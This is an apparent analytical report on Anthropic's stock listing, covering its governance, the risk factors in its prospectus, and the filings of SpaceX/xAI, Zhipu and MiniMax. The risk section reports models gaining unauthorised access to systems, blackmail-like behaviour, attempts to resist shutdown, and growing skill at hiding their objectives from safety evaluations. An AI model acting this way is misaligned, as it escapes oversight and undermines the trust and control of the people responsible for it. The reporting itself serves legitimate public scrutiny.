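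Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. This would be a modest departure from good practice at most companies, but it matters more at Anthropic because the committee can send the Trust's choice for the designated seat to an employee vote. So an executive whom the board supervises helps decide whether the trustees get their fourth director. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so the Trust's directors might be able to change the committee's membership if they held all four seats and voted together.

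The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust appointed both of them to the board. Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that companies usually create when an insider chairs the board, as Daniela Amodei does at Anthropic.

### Large shareholders, pay and insider dealings

Amazon has nearly 15% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google has 14%, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. Amazon's 15% and the 12% cap on converting its notes may describe the same holding, because the cap uses a larger share count that includes options and stock awards. Twelve percent of that count, 15.9 billion shares, is about 1.9 billion shares, or 14.5% of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding.

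The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or 13% of those outstanding. At the $83 offering price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg estimates that these shares make up about 5% of the company.

Salaries are a minor part of the founders' incentives because their stakes are so large. A 1% rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each founder's holding. Shareholders will get an advisory vote on executive pay, as at other listed companies, but the Class F share will decide the result when the founders agree, so the founders will be able to endorse their own pay. Nasdaq does not require independent directors to set that pay, because it exempts controlled companies.

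The pledge to give away 80% weakens the founders' financial motive without removing it. A founder who keeps 20% of a $20 billion stake still has $4 billion. The founder also has a reason to want the shares to rise because that would leave more to give to causes they care about.

Anthropic's most important dealings with its large shareholders are commercial. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Anthropic describes in a filing as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Google can fall outside the rule on insider transactions as long as they hold only Class N shares, but Anthropic has still reported its main contracts with them.

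Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The shares have no vote, but if Anthropic ran short of cash, Broadcom could use its contracts to press for better terms.

### What outsiders knew about the Trust before the filing

Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim instead of enriching beneficiaries. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic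 raised more money. They would also get advance notice of certain important board actions.

Outsiders knew much less about how anyone could override the trustees. On 7 October 2026, loops noted that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were still not public. The charter gave shareholders no way to overrule the Trust, so loops presumed that the unpublished agreement let some large majority dissolve it. Critics had long suspected the same and objected that outsiders couldn't tell how large the majority had to be. If the threshold was 60%, a few big investors might have been able to dissolve the Trust.

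The filing gave the number, 85%, which makes the Trust stronger than its critics feared. It also revealed the designated seat, which makes the Trust weaker than Anthropic usually suggests when it describes the Trust as a body that elects a majority of the board.

Popular AI points out that Anthropic denies in the S-1 that the trustees have authority over strategy or daily management. Days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had called the Trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. But the trustees can do so only by persuading or replacing directors, which is slow compared with the days or weeks a company might take to decide to release a model.

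### Whether the structure protects safety

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in the words of the filing quoted by KSL, and that it needs protection from investors who might push it to put profit first. The argument has some force, because a shareholder who plans to sell next year gains from releasing a model early and bears little of the harm if it later proves dangerous. If such shareholders could elect the board, directors who delayed a release might lose their seats before anyone knew whether the delay had been wise.

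The usual objection is that managers who cannot lose a vote may also become careless or serve themselves, but special voting shares have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class have lagged by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control improves results, because founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are already eager to buy. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays too long, and share returns don't measure how well a company handled a dangerous technology.

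Mowshowitz instead objects that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports this. In late October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, yet none of the four made a career in it. Choosing directors arguably calls for general judgement and independence more than technical knowledge, and the trustees can consult researchers. But if they rely on Anthropic's own researchers, they may find it hard to judge whether the company is taking too much risk. Appointing someone with AI safety expertise to the empty fifth seat could reduce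 this problem.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier is concerned that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might compromise the trustees' independence, though it might also preserve the mission. He had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a powerful model. Without such a rule, the directors the trustees choose might not get to vote on the decisions for which Anthropic created the Trust.

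The employees' role is harder to assess. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back four days later after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of that power, but over only one board seat. Employees may know more than the trustees about how the company handles risk, and could use the vote to protect a director who had raised concerns. But many employees own shares, while the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the employees would be voting on whether to support the trustees against their own managers.

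The structure also does not protect Anthropic from investors who refuse to buy its shares. The company has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on compute, and may need to sell more shares if revenue grows too slowly to cover the payments. Buyers could then demand a lower price or insist on changes before investing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance. The pressure would be greatest if Anthropic were short of cash when safety required a costly delay.

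## What Anthropic's filing says about the dangers of AI

Anthropic justifies its unusual control structure partly by citing the dangers of its technology, which its prospectus describes at length. The risk factors run to about 94 pages and 69,800 words, close to a third of the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's IPO filing and 50,400 in Quantinuum's, a quantum-computing company. Quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to civilisation, so length alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's products are.

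### Why lawyers write so much

Leaving out a material risk could cost a company billions of dollars in investor lawsuits, but investors have little to sue over if it adds a paragraph warning of a harm that never comes. Since 2020 the SEC has required any company with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages, but it sets no limit on the length of the section itself.

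Anthropic's lawyers also had to consider what its own people say in public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". If Anthropic had left extinction out of its risk factors, a plaintiff could have quoted Amodei against it. Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

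The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about existential risk, which helped its brand, but can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. Liability discourages false statements and omissions, but it does little to stop a company from warning too much, so a statement that something "could" happen is weak evidence that managers expect it. Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight, because investors can check them and sue if they are wrong.

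### Events that have already happened

Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, although Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown.

Other admissions concern misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It does not report that anyone has built such a weapon with them, but in September it disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research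 that could have led to biological weapons, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The largest political dispute in the filing is with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

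Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins. Nolan reports that customers might put off buying Claude or demand extra protection in their contracts. That could cost Anthropic more than the lost government sales, since defence contractors have reason to avoid a supplier the Pentagon calls a risk. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks.

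A second federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. Franzen reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic an investigative demand for information about privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Such a demand is not an accusation and may not lead to further action.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for the year, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Yet a private damages claim of that size would be far too small to require a description in the legal section of Anthropic's later reports. The threshold is 10% of current assets, which would be more than $20 billion if the company kept in cash or short-term investments both the money from the listing and the roughly $131 billion it already had. Investors would have to look for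 the claim in the notes to the accounts.

### Exposures specific to Anthropic

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Insurers base their prices on records of past losses, and none exist for an AI catastrophe.

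It is also unclear who is responsible for what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages or placing orders. For example, an agent told to restock a company's warehouse might sign a five-year supply contract. Anthropic says it does not know when such an act would legally bind the customer, or whether the limits on liability in its own contracts would hold up in court. Questions of responsibility already arise in practice. According to ABC News, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026.

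Some of Anthropic's agreements with the outside organisations that evaluate its models do not cap the company's liability for certain third-party claims. This gives evaluators more protection when they test a dangerous model, but Anthropic cannot put an upper limit on what an accident might cost it.

Anthropic's reliance on Claude is another risk. The company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could weaken the safeguards or the training of its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that flaws in Claude could end up "compounding across successive versions" in ways that are hard to detect.

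Suppose Claude helps write the tests for the next Claude and has a blind spot for a certain kind of deception. The tests may miss that deception, and the new model may pass with the same blind spot. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This is among the most important warnings in the filing because Anthropic's other claims about safety are supported by the same measurements. If those measurements become less reliable, good test results will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

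Anthropic also warns, Nolan reports, that morale could fall and employees could leave if they felt the company was not living up to its safety values. The State of AI describes a researcher who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and later told a newspaper that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Few companies would lose staff for releasing a product too soon, but Anthropic might, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful.

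Many other pages cover more ordinary business problems. Anthropic says local opposition to data centres could bring new rules or charges. It admits it has underestimated its compute needs before. It also warns that missing certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early.

### Warnings about AI in general

In the best-known sentence of the filing, Anthropic writes that people within the company and other researchers have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Elsewhere Anthropic refers to "existential risks to society". It also warns that AI could displace workers, help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, and concentrate wealth and power within and between countries.

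Any frontier lab could publish these warnings with few changes, so they don't help an investor choose between labs. A purely financial investor can ignore the risk of human extinction, however likely it is, because someone who kept $83 in the bank instead of buying an Anthropic share would be no better off if humanity died out.

Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving "any frontier AI", including a rival's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The risk of such an accident matters more to the share price than the risk of human extinction, because other investments would still have value after an accident.

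### AI that improves AI

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. It reports that its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It calls the final step, when agents can build and train models themselves, "closing the loop".

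Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, since some of the code may add little and experiments still need time and chips. But Anthropic treats the trend as a business risk. In its October filing, it warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards.

The 2 November amendment strengthened the warning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology report that translates the new passage, Anthropic said that it had already noticed a large acceleration too late and might do so again. The earlier wording had presented this only as a possibility. The lawyers had good reason to change it, given how courts treat companies that describe a past event as hypothetical.

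Anthropic also forecast, in a statement quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans as its models become more capable. Anthropic based the forecast on internal estimates and on expectations for future models. It judged that no current model had crossed the threshold, but it was still assessing the data.

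IT之家 notes that sceptics may see the warning as promotion. An investor who wants exposure to rapidly improving AI could well read it as a reason to buy. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it does not sincerely hold that opinion, or if the opinion is misleading because the company omitted facts about its basis. Anthropic therefore needs real estimates behind the warning, but it does not have to publish them, and investors cannot judge how good they are.

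Anthropic says it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight and an adequate understanding of the process, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of frontier development. Mowshowitz, however, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI develop its own successors, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

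The two positions are compatible if Claude does most of the work and people approve the important steps. But Anthropic warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. People could then remain formally in charge while understanding less and less of what they approve. What the pledge means in practice depends on what Anthropic will count as meaningful oversight.

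### Slowing down alone

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not act alone to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. It will accept evaluators embedded in the company, but thinks the other measures work only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to hold this view. Mills reports that its success depends largely on having the best models, and EconoTimes reports that it warns extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

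Anthropic gives its main argument in the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it does this because the overall risk depends on many developers, which creates a collective action problem. If one lab stops for six months while four others continue, the world may be only slightly safer, and the lab that stopped may lose customers and influence. If all five stop, the danger falls further and none loses ground to the others.

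But every lab can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them slows down. The argument is also weaker for accidents caused by a lab's own models, because a company that delays a model it cannot control prevents any harm from that model, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic has some room to slow down, and Amodei announced on 30 November, after the listing, that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

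### Does Anthropic play down the danger?

Mills calls the warnings the most extreme in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, who often writes about the risk of human extinction from AI, complains instead that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

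The wording supports him, because "Concerns have been raised" leaves readers unsure whether Anthropic's managers share the concerns. The sentence also gives no probability, although Amodei, the chief executive, has given one in public. Ortutay recalls that Amodei also warned in September that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Someone who had read only the filing's sentence about existential risk would not guess that he thought the danger so large or so near.

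Mowshowitz's criticism fits the passage on extinction better than it fits the filing as a whole. Anthropic is much more direct in some other statements, warning that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models' growing skill at concealment could make them harder to assess. Mowshowitz was also writing on 28 October, before the amendment added the warning about imminent acceleration.

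The filing is restrained partly because of its purpose. The SEC requires a company to describe what makes an investment risky, but not to estimate the probability of each event. A lawyer would hesitate to print Amodei's 10% to 25%, since no accepted method exists for calculating such a number and the range would invite questions about its basis. This is a fair reason to leave out the number, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not say in the active voice that its leaders consider the risk serious.

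### What Anthropic spends on safety

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic understates its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A figure for safety spending would help investors judge this, but none appears in the published accounts of the filing. Franzen lists $3.15 billion of personnel expenses for the first half of 2026 and a larger bill for compute and infrastructure. Personnel expenses would normally include safety researchers' pay, and the compute bill would include the chips for their experiments, so neither total shows how much went to safety.

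The form does not require a separate figure for safety spending, and Anthropic would find one hard to define. Training Claude to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If Anthropic counted all such work, it could report a large safety budget while doing only what a purely commercial lab would do. A narrower count might include only the work that Anthropic would drop if it cared only about profit, but managers would have to guess which work that was.

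Some of the most important costs of safety are lost sales, which don't appear in Anthropic's accounts. The company loses sales when it holds back a model for two months, for example, or cuts off customers who break its rules. A record of delayed releases and refused business, with rough estimates of the lost revenue, would show more about its priorities than a single budget line for safety.

### Costs to people who own no shares

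Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow when people let a machine do their work.

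His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. None of these cases involved Claude, so it would be strange for Anthropic to list them in its prospectus. Deskilling is a better example, because Claude's customers include thousands of companies whose programmers could come to depend on it. If those programmers stop checking its work, part of the productivity gain that Claude appears to bring may be offset by later losses.

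Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He says Anthropic's disclosures as a public benefit corporation have so far described effort more than results.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) argues that investors chose to accept the risk in return for a possible profit, while everyone else bears it without having been asked. Limited liability makes this worse. If an accident with Claude caused $2 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose at most the value of their shares, which was about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first trading day. Apart from anything insurers paid, the victims or their governments would have to bear at least the other $700 billion.

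Both critics are right about what a prospectus leaves out, but the omissions reflect the limits of securities law more than a failure by Anthropic. Congress wrote the Securities Act to protect people who buy securities. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that companies must set out the risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. The SEC's staff can judge whether a revenue disclosure is complete, but they have no special knowledge of biological weapons or the effects of chatbots on doctors.

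The form covers harm to others when that harm is likely to cost the company money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Rules on AI itself are a better way to require disclosure of other harms. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Such a law can also apply to labs that stay private and so don't have to write a prospectus.

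### Whether risk factors inform investors

Research suggests that investors learn from risk factor disclosures, but mainly from the specific parts. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) found that US companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that share prices reflected the information. This contradicts the common view that the section is all boilerplate.

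*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count details such as names, places, dates and sums of money in companies' risk factors. When the risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly to the annual report and analysts could better assess the company's risk. By this standard, Anthropic's account of its dispute with the Pentagon should be more useful to investors than its sentence about existential risk, which contains no such details.

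The section may also have become less useful over time. *Are risk factor disclosures still relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that markets reacted less to unexpected risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. One likely reason is that companies began adding warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, which made the important ones harder to find. Important warnings are also hard to find in a section of 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

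These three studies used annual reports, but *The information content of IPO prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010) examined IPO filings. It separated wording shared with recent or similar prospectuses from wording original to the company. Companies with more original content set offer prices closer to the price at which their shares later traded. This does not prove that unusual risk factors improve pricing, because the study covered whole prospectuses and original wording may partly reflect more careful preparation by the company and its banks.

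Changes in wording can be especially informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones and found that companies that changed the text tended to have worse share returns afterwards, particularly if they changed the risk factors. Investors mostly failed to notice the changes at the time. They were less likely to miss Anthropic's change of 2 November, which the press reported within a day, but the finding is still a good reason to compare the risk factors in Anthropic's first annual report line by line with those in its prospectus.

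Direct Message News notes that investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. Those investors may still have taken the warnings seriously. Amodei had talked about catastrophic risk for years, so they could have allowed for it before the filing, and a buyer can believe a company is dangerous and still expect its shares to rise.

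## What the prospectuses of SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed

Three other companies that build AI models published prospectuses before Anthropic did. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed on the Nasdaq in June. Their filings help investors judge whether Anthropic's costs are typical of the industry. SpaceX's prospectus also revealed what Anthropic was paying for compute while it was still private.

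### SpaceX's AI business

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI had acquired X, the social network formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment and states the segment's revenue and operating costs separately from those of its other businesses. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* (2026), the first amendment to its prospectus, gives the segment's results up to March 2026, and SpaceX has since published two quarterly reports.

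| Period | AI revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.96 billion | −$3.97 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | −$1.56 billion | $5.63 billion |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion | $12.73 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | $7.72 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $7.56 billion | About $1.0 billion (estimate) | $16.44 billion |

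The segment's reported loss was smaller in 2024 than in 2023, but the 2023 loss included a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand. Each year's results also included restructuring charges, largely from job cuts at Twitter. Without these items, the segment made $39 million in 2023, when it was little more than a social network, then lost $1.3 billion in 2024 and $5.9 billion in 2025. Most of the change came from research and development spending, which rose from $186 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025.

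The operating losses also understate how much cash the segment was using, because SpaceX buys most of its chips and records their cost as an expense only gradually, through depreciation. In the first nine months of 2026, the segment had $10.9 billion of revenue and about $40 billion of capital spending (Fortune, 2026, for the second quarter's capital spending; EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026, for the third's). Anthropic, which mostly rents its chips, had only $482 million of capital spending in the first half of the year.

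The AI segment's third-quarter profit is an estimate. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole company and $2.37 billion for the connectivity business, which is mostly the Starlink satellite service. That leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets combined. The rocket business lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter, a figure also calculated by subtraction. If it lost the same amount in the third quarter, the AI segment made about $1.0 billion.

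The segment's revenue includes rent from other companies that use SpaceX's chips, so its sudden profit does not necessarily mean that Grok had found a large paying audience. Anthropic's original contract alone was worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the full price, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue.

### What SpaceX revealed about Anthropic's costs

SpaceX published the terms of that contract on 20 May, twelve days before Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on the full term, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison (2026) quoted from the original filing.

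The June amendment added that this right began only after the first three months. Anthropic was therefore committed to about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline sum.

SpaceX also gave the number of chips, about 325,000 Nvidia processors, so Anthropic's full monthly fee works out to about $3,850 per chip, including networking, storage and other related equipment. Virginia Business reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or roughly $8,400 each. Google probably gets newer chips, since it would have little reason to pay more than twice as much for the same ones.

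In May, outsiders could see that one supplier would cost Anthropic $15 billion a year at the full price, nearly a third of the $47 billion run-rate Anthropic reported that month. They could also see that Anthropic had bought much of its capacity without a long commitment. Months later, Anthropic's own prospectus showed how heavily it relied on such deals.

Anthropic could not keep these terms private because SpaceX had to disclose them. The contract was worth about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, so SpaceX could hardly have called it immaterial. A contract of the same size would matter far less to Amazon or Google, whose revenue is many times larger. A private lab's costs are therefore most likely to become public when it buys from a smaller company that is about to list. SpaceX also disclosed the terms of a deal with Cursor, a private company that makes programming tools.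 SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and could owe it $10 billion in fees if SpaceX ended the agreement.

SpaceX has been less specific since listing. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the second-quarter filing attributed 19.5% of revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which is probably Anthropic. Total revenue was $7.81 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026), so this customer accounted for about $1.5 billion.

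If Customer B is Anthropic, that figure helps estimate how much the reduced fee saved it. Two months at the full price would have cost $2.5 billion, about $1.0 billion more than SpaceX recorded. That difference roughly equals Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter. But not all of the $1.0 billion was a discount, because SpaceX was still adding capacity during those months and the contract may have started partway through May. Anthropic's profit depended at least partly on not yet having received, or paid for, all the compute it had ordered.

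### Zhipu's revenue and compute costs

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, sells its models mainly to businesses. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it first planned to list in Shanghai but turned to Hong Kong after getting no response from China's securities regulator. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* explains that Zhipu listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which lets technology companies list while they are still spending heavily on research and losing money. The listing raised HK$4.17 billion (about $535 million) after costs, and Zhipu planned to spend 70% of it on developing models.

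Zhipu's revenue was 57.4 million yuan in 2022, 124.5 million in 2023 and 312.4 million in 2024, according to prospectus figures given by Webull. Its net loss in 2024 was 2.96 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global, more than nine times its revenue that year.

Zhipu disclosed more than SpaceX about its research compute. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on computing services. The computing services alone cost six times its revenue for the same period, which was 191 million yuan.

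Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, up 132%, so it sold almost three times as much in the second half as in the first. It still had an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan. In June 2026 Caixin Global reported that Zhipu wanted to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, about four times what it had raised in Hong Kong five months earlier. Zhipu and MiniMax had both recently raised the prices that software makers pay to use their models, because demand was strong and they were short of computing capacity.

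### MiniMax's losses and its ties to Alibaba

MiniMax earns most of its money from consumers outside China who subscribe to apps such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the chatbot Talkie. MiniMax (2026) reports revenue of $79 million for 2025, up 159%, with more than 70% from international markets. It also reports 236 million users to date and 214,000 business customers and developers. Revenue is about 33 cents per user, so most users must have paid nothing. The counts do not show how much MiniMax depends on its largest customers.

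MiniMax's net loss quadrupled to $1.87 billion in 2025, but taibo.cn reports that $1.59 billion of this came from revaluing financial liabilities, mainly preferred shares held by investors. These liabilities grew because the company's valuation rose, as happened with most of Anthropic's half-year loss. MiniMax's adjusted net loss rose only from $244 million to $251 million, while revenue more than doubled. On this measure, it lost about $8 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $3.20 in 2025. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists, so MiniMax, unlike Anthropic, should be able to stop recording such charges.

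MiniMax also buys compute from one of its shareholders. Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* reports from the prospectus that the Chinese technology group Alibaba indirectly held 13.66% of MiniMax, but only 3.64% of the votes. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax bought $58.4 million of cloud services from Alibaba, more than its total revenue of $53.4 million. Alibaba bought only $23,300 of services from MiniMax. Such small purchases are evidence that Alibaba was not supporting MiniMax's sales, though its investment may have helped MiniMax pay for Alibaba's services.

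### The three side by side

The best year to compare is 2025, because all three companies have published full-year accounts for it. The dollar figures for Zhipu use a rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| | SpaceX (AI segment) | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $3.20 billion | 724 million yuan ($106 million) | $79 million |
| Revenue growth, 2025 | 22% | 132% | 159% |
| Loss, 2025 | Operating loss of $6.36 billion | Adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan ($470 million) | Adjusted net loss of $251 million; net loss of $1.87 billion |
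| Compute costs | At least $3.1 billion for research, 2025 | 1.15 billion yuan ($170 million) for research, first half of 2025 | $58.4 million to Alibaba for all uses, first nine months of 2025 |
| Customers | Anthropic and Google named in the prospectus, with monthly fees | Mainly businesses | Mainly consumers abroad |
| What these figures leave out | xAI's results without X | Compute used to serve customers | How the Alibaba bill divides between research and service |

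The $3.1 billion for SpaceX is a minimum because it includes only the increase in chip depreciation, infrastructure and cloud costs in the research budget from 2024 to 2025. It excludes what the segment was already spending in 2024.

### What blocks a direct comparison

SpaceX's figures are the least suitable for judging what it costs to build a frontier model. Nearly all of the AI segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X. In early 2026 the segment's advertising revenue fell by $100 million because X was rebuilding its advertising system, a change unrelated to Grok. By the third quarter, much of the segment's revenue was rent. An investor who divided the segment's revenue by its research costs would get a ratio that combined a social network, a rental business and an AI lab.

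A segment's accounts also stop at the operating result. SpaceX borrowed to pay for AI chips, but the interest appears only in the company-wide accounts. A separate lab with the same debts would have to subtract that interest when calculating its net profit or loss.

Adjusted figures are even harder to compare, because companies exclude different costs. Excluding depreciation and amortisation, share-based pay and restructuring charges reduces SpaceX's AI loss for 2025 from $6.36 billion to $1.24 billion. Depreciation and amortisation account for $3.6 billion of the difference. If one lab owned its chips and another rented identical ones, each at a cost of $100 million a year, SpaceX's method would exclude that cost for the owner but include it for the renter. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its adjusted operating income includes a cost that SpaceX's measure mostly excludes.

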